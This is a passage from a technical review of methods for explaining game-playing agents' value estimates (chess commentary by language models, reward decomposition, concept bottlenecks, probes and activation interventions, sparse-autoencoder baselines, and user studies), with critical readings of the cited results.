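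The last column gives the share of ideas from expert annotations that the commentary mentioned. For GPT-5.4, this share was about 44% both with and without tools. Access to the engine made the model's statements more accurate but didn't help it choose what to write about. But the experts' list isn't complete, so a text that explains a different sound idea gets no credit for it.

The true error rates may be higher. Four experienced players agreed with ACT-Eval 83% to 94% of the time when it marked a claim as wrong, but only 14% to 57% of the time when it marked a claim as right. It also missed 21% of the 29 errors that all four players had confidently identified, and the same judge missed 48% without chess tools.

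Scores from a judge without tools can be very misleading. Kim and colleagues evaluated commentary with a language model that received reference comments and engine analysis. Hebbar and colleagues applied that method to 264 texts in which at least half of the sub-claims were wrong, and it still gave 39.8% of them at least 4 out of 5 for relevance.

Claim-by-claim checking leaves out statements that software can't verify, including purely strategic ones. For example, software can verify "The bishop attacks h7" but may not be able to verify "White has long-term pressure." Even an explanation with no errors may not reflect how the agent evaluates the position.

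### Choices for anyone building such a system

The explanation for a move depends on which alternative it is compared with. Suppose the best move wins a pawn and keeps the king safe, a second move keeps the king safe without winning the pawn, and a third wins the pawn but exposes the king. The best move is better than the second because it wins a pawn and better than the third because it keeps the king safe. Both explanations are correct, so the text should include the alternative move.

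For a player reviewing a game, the obvious alternative is the move they played, as in the Carlsen–Anand example. When there is no such move, a reasonable default is BinProp's rule for its test positions, which uses the second-best move or one close to it in value, provided the best move is clearly better. If several moves have almost the same value, the system should probably report this instead of searching for a reason to prefer one of them.

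Deciding how many concepts to name is harder. CCC supplies five and BinProp three, but neither study compares different numbers. BinProp's chess results give some reason to name fewer. Its average score would have been 0.356 instead of 0.235 if it had always used only the one of its three chosen motifs that generalised best, so the other motifs tend to dilute the explanation. A count of motifs can also be misleading, because one motif can cover several ideas. One of Fable 5's motifs is true if the side to move has a profitable capture, a weak pawn to attack, an advanced passed pawn or an attack on the king, among other possibilities. The text should mention only the part that applies.

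Cui and colleagues' results support showing the line of play, at least when the reader has to choose a move. The line also lets the reader check claims about future events, such as the capture that follows the pawn move to d5. It should come from the engine where possible, since about a third of even Queen's predicted lines contain a mistake. One line may not be enough, because the students did worse with generated text when the opponent deviated from the main line. But a tree of every reply soon becomes too large to read. A builder could show the main line and the one reply most likely to mislead the player, and use the concepts to explain what the two have in common.

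## Training agents whose values pass through concepts

When a language model explains a chess network's value estimate, the reasons it gives may not be the ones the network used. An alternative is to train an agent to compute its value estimate from named parts, either types of reward or concepts, so that the parts are available along with the estimate.

### Splitting a value by type of reward

Designers often add several kinds of reward together, such as points for a delivery and penalties for a collision. If $C$ is the set of reward types, the total reward is $R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a)$. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the action value splits in the same way:

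$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here $Q_c$ is the discounted reward of type $c$ that the agent can expect. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) studies this reward decomposition as a form of explanation and reports that researchers first used it to speed up learning. One network can learn all the parts, with a separate output for each type. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that such an agent learned about as well as an ordinary one in a driving simulation.

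The parts add up to the total value only if they are all computed for the same future behaviour. Suppose the next state offers one action with parts (3, 0) and another with parts (0, 2). If each part were computed using the action that maximises it, the total would be 5, but no action has a total above 3. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) therefore updates every part using the action with the highest total.

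In a strategy game, an agent might compare attacking with retreating like this (the numbers are invented):

| Reward type | Attack | Retreat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the enemy | +6 | +1 | +5 |
| Own losses | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Winning the battle | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Action value | +5 | +3 | +2 |

The last column is a reward difference explanation, one of two formats that *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The other, the minimal sufficient explanation, gives only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the damage to the enemy (+5) alone outweighs the extra losses (−4), so this explanation can leave out the battle's result.

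*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports values from the Atari game *Gopher*. Moving left had a value of 0.882 for the gopher reward and 0.683 for the ground reward, while moving left and firing had values of 0.486 and 0.73. The agent's preference for moving left comes entirely from the gopher reward, since moving left scores 0.396 higher on that reward and 0.047 lower on the ground reward.

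Each part of the value is still an unexplained number. Lu and colleagues trained a robot arm to pick up cubes in a set order of colours, with one reward for colour and one for shape. It chose a blue cube (colour value 0.557, shape value 0.516) over a red one (colour value 0.017, shape value 0.745). The difference in colour value explains the choice, but nothing explains why one cube has a higher shape value than another. The researchers also used a language model to put the numbers into words, but two of the numerical differences in the prompt they published are wrong, and one of those has the wrong sign.

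### Games with a single reward

Reward decomposition needs a reward with several parts. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model finds these parts by rewriting the code of the reward function. In chess and Go, however, the only reward is the result of the game. A value of 0.3 would therefore decompose into a single contribution of 0.3 from the result, which doesn't explain the value.

Counting wins and losses separately would only give the win, draw and loss probabilities that some chess networks already output. Another option is to split the value by time, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) does for other games. In chess, this would show when the agent expects to win, but not why. A designer could add parts to the value by rewarding captures, but the agent would then have a different goal and might decline a winning sacrifice.

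### Computing the value from concepts

A concept bottleneck divides the value by concept, so it can work with a single reward. One part of the network, $g$, predicts concepts from the state, and another, $f$, computes the output from those predictions alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = g(s) \qquad v = f(\hat{\mathbf{c}})$$

A combined loss trains both parts. For a chess value network, it could be

$$L = (v - y)^2 + \lambda \sum_j (\hat{c}_j - c_j)^2$$

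where $y$ is the result of the game, $c_j$ is the correct label for concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the labels matter. The first term makes the value accurate, and the second makes each unit predict its concept.

Suppose $f$ uses the weights from the earlier worked position (0.30 for material, 0.20 for mobility and 0.25 for king safety), followed by tanh. The network predicts +1 for material, +0.5 for mobility and 0 for king safety, so the value is $\tanh(0.40) \approx 0.38$. A player sees that the king is unsafe and changes the 0 to −1, which lowers the value to $\tanh(0.15) \approx 0.15$. There is no residual, because $f$ computes the value from the concepts alone. If $f$ were a larger neural network, the correction would work the same way, but the concepts would no longer have simple additive contributions.

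A poor list of concepts harms the agent's play, as it did for the agents that Raman and colleagues studied. One solution is to add a few unlabelled units alongside the concepts.

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) tested both designs in a game of tag between two teams of robots. Their bottleneck produces actions rather than values. The defenders predict five kinds of concept, including which side the attackers will come from and whether an opponent is close enough to tag. The table shows the defenders' win rates with two robots on each side, before and after a program replaced wrong concept predictions with correct ones.

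| Model | Simulation | Simulation, corrected | Real robots | Real robots, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts only | 83% | 84% | 25% | 95% |
| Some concepts plus unlabelled units | 51% | 55% | 10% | 0% |
| No concepts | 19% | – | 35% | – |

The concept-only model did badly on real robots because it predicted the concepts incorrectly there. With the correct concepts, it won almost every game, so its mapping from concepts to actions still worked. The mixed model didn't recover, but it also lacked the concepts for the opponents' position and orientation, so the unlabelled units may not be the cause. Each real-world figure comes from only 20 games.

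Correcting more concepts doesn't always improve play. With real robots, correcting only position and orientation raised the concept-only model's win rate to 80%. When two more concepts were corrected, but not the attackers' strategy, the win rate was 60%. A user who fixes one obvious mistake may therefore make the agent play worse.

### Dividing a team's value

Two systems compute the values of cooperating agents through concept bottlenecks. Both use StarCraft II battles, in which each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and a foraging game, in which agents must often work together to collect food. The agents share one reward, so training must estimate how much each agent contributes to the team's value.

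Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, make this division depend on 16 "cooperation concepts". Their method, CMQ (Concepts learning for Multi-agent Q-learning), calculates the team's value as

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_k \alpha_k \hat{Q}_k + f(s) \qquad \hat{Q}_k = p_k Q_k^+ + (1 - p_k) Q_k^-$$

For each concept $k$, the network combines the agents' own action values in two ways, one for when the concept is present ($Q_k^+$) and one for when it is absent ($Q_k^-$). It mixes the two results into $\hat{Q}_k$ according to $p_k$, the estimated probability that the concept is present. The concept also has a weight, $\alpha_k$. If $Q_k^+ = 5$, $Q_k^- = 3$ and $p_k = 0.1$, then $\hat{Q}_k = 3.2$. A user who knows that the concept is present can set $p_k$ to 1, which raises $\hat{Q}_k$ to 5.

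CMQ generally outperformed the methods it was compared with. Ge and colleagues report an average improvement in win rate of nearly 20% on the hardest StarCraft maps, although CMQ wasn't the best on every map. They describe how to correct a concept but report no results from doing so.

A user would probably struggle to know which concept to correct, because the loss contains only the error in the team's value and nothing ties a concept to a human idea. Each agent chooses its actions from its own action values, which CMQ computes before it uses the concepts. Correcting a concept after training would therefore change the estimate of the team's value without changing the agents' actions.

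Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, instead put the bottleneck inside each agent. Their system, ELV, has 16 concept slots, each holding 16 numbers, and computes an agent's action values from a weighted sum of the slots:

$$Q_i = \mathbf{w}\sum_k (\alpha_k + \beta_k)\,\mathbf{c}_k + b$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ depends on how relevant slot $k$ is to the team's overall situation, and $\beta_k$ depends on how the slot combines with other agents' concepts. The loss adds three terms to the usual value error. They train the slots so that the network can reconstruct what the agent sees, reconstruct the state of the whole game from all the agents' concepts, and predict the next concepts.

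ELV learned faster or won more often than the other methods on most of the difficult maps. The concepts may account for only part of this advantage. During training, agents also received a bonus for reaching situations where their concepts were hard to predict, and without it they did much worse on one of the hardest maps. In addition, the weights depend on the concepts of the whole team, so an ELV agent has information that agents in some of the other methods lack.

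ELV has no concept labels either. To name the slots, Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each one affected the reconstruction of each feature, and matched every feature with a slot. For a battle of three units against five, this named 11 of the 16 slots. They then fixed one slot at a time as absent or present for whole games. The unmodified team won every game.

| Feature matched with the slot | Win rate, always absent | Win rate, always present |
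|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0% | 30% |
| The agent's own state | 0% | 60% |
| Enemy 1 | 10% | 20% |
| Movement | 10% | 70% |
| Enemy 5 | 70% | 80% |
| Teammate 2 | 90% | 90% |

Each figure comes from ten games, so the small drops mean little, but the large ones show that the agents rely on some of the slots, though not that the slots are named correctly. The five enemies are all of the same type, yet the agent lost every game with the slot for enemy 3 switched off and only three with the slot for enemy 5 switched off, so the slots may contain more than their names suggest. The names are also more like a list of inputs than ideas such as concentrating fire on one enemy.

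ELV comes close to explaining a value, because its formula gives each slot's exact share of an action value. Researchers could report these shares, or the change in $Q_i$ when they alter a slot. Sun and colleagues measured the change in win rate instead.

### Sixty-four concepts in Go

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) uses a much narrower bottleneck for Go on a 7×7 board. The system, PRISM, starts with a trained agent whose network turns each position into 128 numbers. The K-means algorithm sorts these sets of numbers into 64 clusters, assigning each position to the cluster with the nearest average. A new policy then learns to play with only the current position's cluster number as input, so it can't distinguish between positions in the same cluster.

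To test whether the clusters matter, Pravetz took 500 positions and gave the policy five wrong cluster numbers for each. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions. The cluster number is the policy's only input, so some effect was inevitable, and the very small p-value reported for this result adds little. The 69.4% rate mainly shows how often different clusters lead to different moves.

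A second test replaced the policy's move with a random legal one whenever a particular cluster was active. The unmodified policy won every game against the Go program GnuGo.

| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% |

C16 matters far more than C47, although it is active less than half as often. A system that chose which concepts to mention by frequency would therefore rank these two in the wrong order. But the test doesn't show what C16 means, and nobody has named it. It may just contain the positions where a bad move does the most damage. Playing random moves in a random 15.4% of positions would show how much of the drop is specific to C16.

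The win rates are also weak evidence about strategy. One of the other agents in the study won 98% of its games against GnuGo even though it put every position into the same cluster and so always preferred the same move. The clusters change considerably when K-means starts from a different random seed. In the Atari game *Breakout*, the method failed completely because the clusters didn't capture which way the ball was moving.

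PRISM's tests measure moves and wins, so they don't show whether the clusters explain a value. A value estimate might have changed a lot in the 30.6% of interventions where the move stayed the same, and in the rest the two moves might have been equally good. The random-move test doesn't involve a value estimate. One could study values by training a value output on the cluster numbers and recording how the output changes when the number does. With 64 clusters, it could give at most 64 different values, which is probably too few for a game like chess.

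### What else a concept unit can carry

Even with labelled concepts, a bottleneck may let other information through. Suppose a unit for king safety outputs 0.80 when the king is safe and 0.90 when the opponent's queen is also undefended. Both outputs correctly indicate a safe king, so the concept loss is small, but the value head can use the difference to detect that the queen is undefended. An explanation would then credit king safety with value that comes from the undefended queen. Correcting the unit to exactly 1 would also erase the information about the queen.

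Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this is a flaw in the design. The usual loss requires a unit to contain its concept, but not to exclude anything else. Their remedy is a third term in the loss, which penalises a unit for containing anything that its concept label can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the term amounts to

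$$\gamma\,(z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the unit's output before added noise, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Outputs of 2.6 and 3.4 would both mean "present", and the penalty pulls both towards 3. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides small differences that remain.

The experiments used image recognition, not reinforcement learning. In the table, leakage measures how much the units reveal about task-relevant facts outside the concept list, beyond what the concepts themselves reveal. It is the percentage of uncertainty about those facts that this extra information removes.

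| Images | Measure | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | With strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects on a robot arm | Leakage | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| | Task accuracy | 100% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Birds | Leakage | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| | Task accuracy | 77.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Everyday objects and animals | Leakage | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| | Task accuracy | 72.1% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

On the robot-arm images, almost all of the ordinary bottleneck's success depended on information outside its concepts. The remedy removed that information and most of the accuracy with it. On everyday photographs, it removed very little. Correcting concepts generally worked better with a weak or moderate penalty, but in an ordinary bottleneck, correcting several sometimes increased the errors.

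This objection applies strongly to CMQ and ELV. Both borrow from concept embedding models, which represent each concept by mixing two sets of numbers. In Almudévar and colleagues' tests, this design sometimes leaked more than an ordinary network. ELV also trains its slots to help reconstruct everything the agent sees, which favors storing extra information in them. The remedy can't be applied directly to either system because it requires concept labels. PRISM leaks much less in this sense, since a choice among 64 numbers can carry at most six bits, but its clusters have no agreed meaning.

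For a chess value, the choice between a strict and a leaky bottleneck resembles the choice about residuals. A strict bottleneck with only the three concepts from the worked position would lose the part of the value that they don't explain, and the agent would probably play worse. A leaky one could keep that part by encoding it in the concept units, where a reader would mistake it for king safety or mobility.

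### Choosing between the two routes

Training an agent with named parts makes the most sense when someone already plans to train one and the parts are easy to define. If a delivery robot has separate rewards for speed and safety, its designers can see exactly how much each contributes to its action values. Concept bottlenecks also let a user correct wrong concept predictions. As with the tag robots, this can restore an agent's performance when those predictions fail in a new setting.

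Post hoc explanation is the only option for an agent that already exists. A new chess agent with a bottleneck would have its own values, so explaining them wouldn't explain AlphaZero's or Leela's. Post hoc methods also don't weaken the agent, and researchers can try a new list of concepts without retraining it. When the list doesn't fully account for the agent's values, they can report the residual, which a leaky bottleneck hides. For strong chess and Go programs, post hoc explanation currently looks like the better choice, because none of these bottleneck systems has been shown to match such programs using concepts that players would recognise.

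## Checking that an explanation is true of the agent

Suppose a chess network gives a position a low value for White, and a system explains this with the words "White's king is unsafe". A player can see from the board that the king is in danger, but can't see from it whether the network's estimate depends on that danger.

### Four claims and their tests

Anyone who offers this explanation is making four claims, which need different tests:

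| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| White's king is unsafe in this position. | Apply a rule to the board, or ask strong players. |
| The network represents king safety. | Train a probe and compare its score on new positions with the baselines. |
| The network's value depends on king safety. | Change king safety, on the board or in the activations, and measure the change in the value. |
| King safety accounts for most of the low value. | Compare its measured effect with the whole value and report the remainder. |

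Evidence for one claim about a concept is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Software that catches factual errors in chess commentary tests only whether the concept holds in the position. A probe tests whether the network represents the concept, but a network can represent king safety and use it only to choose moves, not to estimate value.

A small residual is also weak evidence that an explanation covers most of the value, because a weighted sum of concepts can match the value through correlations. A better test is whether the explanation predicts what happens when the concepts change. In the earlier worked position, material, mobility and king safety together contributed 0.15 to a value of 0.42 before tanh. If these contributions are right, neutralising all three concepts in the network should lower that value to 0.27. Neutralising them one at a time would show whether errors in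 the separate contributions had cancelled out.

State2Explanation gives evidence for only one of the four claims, that the concept holds in the position. Das and colleagues took the concept labels from rules about the game, not from the agent's value function. If one agent valued a move for blocking a win and another valued the same move for being in the centre, the method would give the same explanation for both.

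Das and colleagues trained one agent with bonuses for these concepts, so there is reason to expect its values to depend on them, but they didn't measure whether they do. A simple test would be to take a move that blocks three-in-a-row, edit the board so that there is nothing to block, and see whether the agent's value for the move falls relative to the alternatives. About half of the labelled moves have no concept, so the system explains none of the value of those moves.

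### Representation and use in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AlphaZero agent represents concepts and whether it acts on them. The agent plays Hex, in which two players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Beginners soon learn the bridge, a pattern in which two of a player's pieces both touch the same two empty cells. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other.

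The study covers nine concepts on a 9×9 board. Seven are useful patterns like the bridge. The other two describe cells that nobody should fill: dead cells, which can't affect the result, and captured cells, which one player can make dead by replying correctly.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards and trained a linear probe on every layer of the network. Boards without the concept contained the same kinds of pieces, but scattered so that they didn't form the pattern. For comparison, the researchers applied the same rearrangement of cells to every board and trained new probes. This kept all the information but destroyed the geometry that defines a concept such as the bridge. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on normal boards minus the accuracy on rearranged ones.

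The behavioural tests used 100 boards per concept. For the useful patterns, the opponent attacked the pattern, and the agent would lose unless it found the right reply. The threat of losing was necessary because AlphaZero has no incentive to win quickly, so in an unforced position it may ignore a bridge if another route also wins. For dead and captured cells, the tests checked whether the agent avoided filling them for the rest of a game against itself.

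By the end of training, the agent could use all seven useful patterns to win, and the probes detected most concepts much better on normal boards than on rearranged ones. Patterns that could win at once were easiest to read from the last layers, and those not yet connected to the edges from the middle layers.

The two kinds of test disagreed in several cases:

- **Use before representation.** During training, the agent began to pass the behavioural tests before the probes improved. Tree search also passed them earlier than the network's own policy did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search finds the concepts and the network later learns them from search. At the stage in between, bridges could help explain the agent's play or its searched value, but probably not its network's value.
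- **Use with little selectivity.** Probes could easily detect the two patterns for ladders (chains of forced moves along an edge) even on rearranged boards, perhaps because these patterns can occur in only a few places. Their selectivity was therefore low, although the agent used both patterns correctly.
- **Useless moves.** Even at the end of training, the agent filled dead or captured cells in about 25% of the tests. The probes also did worse on these concepts than on most others.

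The agent may still recognise dead cells even though it plays useless moves. In one endgame from the study, most moves had values above 0.98, and the agent took longer than necessary to win in 49 of 100 continuations. A player might criticise a move for filling a dead cell, and the criticism would be true of the board. But if every move wins, the wasted move doesn't change the expected result, so the value need not depend on it.

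Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal test linking the representations to the agent's play. They also point out that the agent could pass all the forced tests by following one general rule, to interrupt the opponent's chain when it is about to win. They didn't test the value head either, so it remains open whether the network's value depends on bridges.

### Changing the board and the activations

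The most direct way to test whether the value depends on a concept is to edit the position. To test king safety, a researcher could move a pawn from in front of White's king to the other side of the board and compare the network's values before and after. This keeps material the same but also changes the pawn structure, so it helps to make several edits that expose the king in different ways, along with similar edits that leave it safe. If only the edits that expose the king lower the value, king safety is the likely cause.

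Researchers can also change the activations directly. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a concept vector of length 1 and $m$ the average of $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{z}$ over many positions. Then

$$\mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} + \alpha\mathbf{u} \;\;\text{(adding the concept)} \qquad \mathbf{z}' = \mathbf{z} - (\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{z} - m)\,\mathbf{u} \;\;\text{(removing it)}$$

The later layers run as usual on the modified activations $\mathbf{z}'$, and the effect is the new value minus the old one. Removing a concept sets the activations' component along the concept's direction to its average, so a probe that uses this direction gives every position the same score.

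Any large enough push can disturb a network, so the effect should be compared with that of equally large pushes along random directions. For removal, this means moving the activations by the same distance, $|\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{z} - m|$, along each random direction. Removing random directions would be too easy a comparison, because in a layer with thousands of activations, $\mathbf{z}$ extends only a little way along most of them, and removing one changes almost nothing. Trying several values of $\alpha$ also helps, since a large push may produce activations that never occur in real positions.

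To test an explanation of the value function, an intervention must change a layer that feeds the value head, and its effect on the value must be measured. For most of the interventions described so far, the effect was measured on something else, such as puzzle solutions, move probabilities or, for PRISM's clusters in Go, games won.

### A successful probe with no effect on the value

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the value head computes $v = \tanh(0.5z_2)$. In these four invented positions, king safety is 1 if White's king is safe and −1 if it isn't:

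| Position | King safety | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Value | Value after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

A probe that reads only $z_1$ predicts king safety perfectly, so the concept vector is (1, 0). The value is also higher whenever the king is safe, so a weighted sum of concepts would give king safety a large weight. But removing the concept vector sets $z_1$ to its average of 0 and leaves every value unchanged, because the value head doesn't use $z_1$.

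Moving the activations in random directions confirms that the value head can respond to changes of this size. In position D, removal moves the activations by a distance of 1. Moving them the same distance along (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.4, 0) and raises the value from −0.38 to 0. Moving them along (0.6, −0.8) gives (−0.4, −1.6) and lowers it to −0.66.

The value could still depend on king safety. In all four positions, $z_2$ is positive when the king is safe and negative when it isn't, so a new probe could detect king safety even after the removal. If $z_2$ measures how well White's pieces defend the king, the value does depend on king safety, but through a different direction. If it measures material, the value doesn't depend on king safety, and material and king safety are only correlated in these positions. Moving the defenders away from the king without changing the material would distinguish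 the two cases. After a result like this, a researcher should train a new probe and edit the board before ruling out the concept.

### Testing an agent's predictions against rules

Some tests of an agent's values don't need probes or concept vectors. In *Beyond Value*, Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022) let people write rules that an agent's predictions should obey and then search for violations. Their agent plays Tug-of-War, a real-time strategy game built on the StarCraft II engine. Each player has a base at the end of two lanes and buys buildings that produce units, which march towards the enemy. Before each 30-second wave, the agent searches two waves ahead. It uses one learned model to predict the next state, another to choose which actions to consider, and a third to estimate the probability of winning.

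A rule can concern a single state, a change from one state to the next, or a symmetry. To test symmetry, the system swaps the two lanes or the two players and runs the agent's models again. The developers examined one game that the agent had lost, with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted changes of state:

| Rule | Violations |
|---|---|
| The enemy's top base can't gain health | 26,540 |
| A base can't lose health if the opponent has no buildings | 6,311 |
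| The agent's own top base can't gain health | 2,403 |
| There can't be "immortal" units without a building that produces them | 663 |

This agent won 80% to 90% of its games against several other agents, so its results alone would not have exposed these errors. Because the agent makes such errors, a faithful explanation of its choices can be wrong about the game. If the agent rates an action poorly because it predicts that the enemy's base will regain health, which is impossible, a faithful explanation has to include that prediction.

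Lam and colleagues then gave the system to seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but did not know the game. After a 30-minute tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The researchers judged that 98 followed from the game's rules, 12 described things that usually hold, and 16 were wrong. Of the 110 usable rules, 41 concerned the predicted chance of winning or losing. The agent broke at least one of these, the rule that a player whose base in a lane has no health left should have no chance of winning in that lane.

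Symmetry rules are especially useful for testing whether an explanation is complete. If swapping the lanes changes the agent's chance of winning, its value function depends on the lane itself, and an explanation that mentions only health and units is incomplete. A similar test in chess would be to mirror a position left to right when neither side can castle, since this shouldn't change the expected result.

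However, the developers chose a lost game, and their counts include many similar states from the same search trees. They did not test whether the violations changed the agent's decisions. The method needs states that people can read, which rules out agents such as MuZero that search through learned internal states. A violation may also reflect a mistake in the rule, as with the 16 wrong rules.

### Concepts that fade in deeper layers

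Lomasov and colleagues, who tested probes on Chess960, also compared probe accuracy across the layers of their chess network. The probes detected human concepts with about 70% to 85% accuracy in layers 2 to 5, but typically with only 50% to 65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the network's representations become less human as it gets closer to choosing a move.

This network's developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations rather than by reinforcement learning, as Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek note in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). The fading may therefore not apply to agents trained by self-play. In AlphaZero, most chess concepts remained about as easy to read in the second half of the network, and some Hex concepts were easiest to read from the last layers.

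Even in this network, a concept that fades in later layers may still influence the output. Early layers could use king safety to lower an internal estimate, and later layers would then use only that estimate. A probe for king safety would fail at layer 15, even though removing the concept at layer 5 would change the output. Lomasov and colleagues used only probes, so they can't rule this out.

Their Chess960 result is also weaker than their summary suggests. They describe a 10–20% drop in accuracy across all methods when probes trained on standard chess are tested on Chess960, but the drops in their results range from about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only four of the 18 reach 10. However, the network plays much worse at Chess960, so it may well represent some concepts less clearly there.

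### Look-ahead that doesn't decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues studied a Leela Chess Zero network that prior work had found to look ahead without search. They fed activations from intermediate layers directly to the policy head, to see which move the network would output if it stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 that seemed to require look-ahead.

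The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. To test it, Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece added or removed, and copied the activations into the original run one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the player's next move would land had an unusually large effect. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting a single connection that carries information about that next move lowered the probability of the correct first move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

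Citing only look-ahead would therefore identify something the network represents and uses, but would not explain its choice. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the choice to learned preferences for safe play. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the king and reduced the opponent's threats, whereas 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice.

To test this, they shifted the activations against these preferences and compared the results with those from 50 random directions. The best shift, in layer 13, made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It raised the share solved in a general set of 10,000 puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the results for the random directions. With this shift, the network also solved 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles.

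This is good evidence that a preference for safety affects the choice of move, but weaker evidence that it explains the forgetting. With the same shift, the network solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The shift may simply make the network more aggressive, which helps in puzzles that reward sacrifices. At this setting, the network newly solved 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. These causal tests cover only one network.

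The result means something different for values, because the value head usually didn't cause the error. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it gave a better winning chance to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move the network preferred. This comparison is somewhat easier than choosing the move, since the value head evaluates positions one move later. Still, it would be wrong to say that the network preferred the other move because it gave the sacrifice a lower value. With enough search, which combines the move probabilities with the values, the engine finds the correct moves again.

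### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Features found by sparse autoencoders also need to be compared with chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common.

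The variance that Lin and colleagues' transcoders explained in Leela therefore doesn't show, by itself, that their features are the ones the network uses.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on language models, where nobody knows the true features, and compared them with versions whose parts were partly or completely fixed at random values. In their main comparison, the random versions scored close to the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe the features, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output.

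This is less bad than the word "random" suggests, because the feature directions in the most successful baseline could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. That leaves considerable room for learning. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to its start, while two random directions in one of these models typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the scores for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 after full training.

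Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* supports that criticism by reporting that autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores whether the language model they analyse is trained or has random weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering a model's output, but it responds to a different challenge and doesn't answer the results with random baselines.

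None of this work tests game-playing agents, and Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders. In the Leela study, chess players rated transcoder features as much more consistent than ordinary neurons, but nobody has compared those features with features from a transcoder whose parts are fixed at random values. That comparison would show how much of the consistency comes from training the transcoder.

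### What to report with an explanation

Someone who publishes a concept-based explanation of a value should include:

- the exact output it explains (the network's value, the value after search or the choice of move) and the version of the agent
- the definition of each concept and the evidence that it holds in this position
- the probe's score and its baselines, along with the type of positions used
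- the change in the value when the concept changes on the board and in the activations, compared with random directions of equal size
- the part of the value that the named concepts leave unexplained
- how the examples were chosen, and how many positions or features the method failed to explain

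## Checking that an explanation helps people

An explanation of a value estimate can describe the agent accurately and still be useless to its reader. A chess player could do little with a list of 30 network features and their measured effects on the value, however accurate. People can also like an explanation they learn nothing from. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on people, and the right test depends on how those people want to use the explanation.

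### Matching the measure to the purpose

| What the reader wants | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| To play better | Results in new games without explanations, compared with earlier games |
| To know what the agent will do | Predictions of its moves, or of which position it values more |
| To know when to distrust the agent | How often people accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones |
| To feel informed | Ratings of satisfaction, clarity or trust |

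A good result on one measure doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A beginner who learns to block three in a row will probably win more games of Connect 4 but may be no better at predicting a strong agent's moves. If an agent overrates a kind of position, an accurate account of its reasons will help a player predict its moves, but a player who adopts those reasons may play worse. Satisfaction ratings are useful to a developer who wants to know whether customers will keep reading the explanations, but they are poor evidence of anything else. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) cites a survey that found satisfaction to be among the most common measures in the field.

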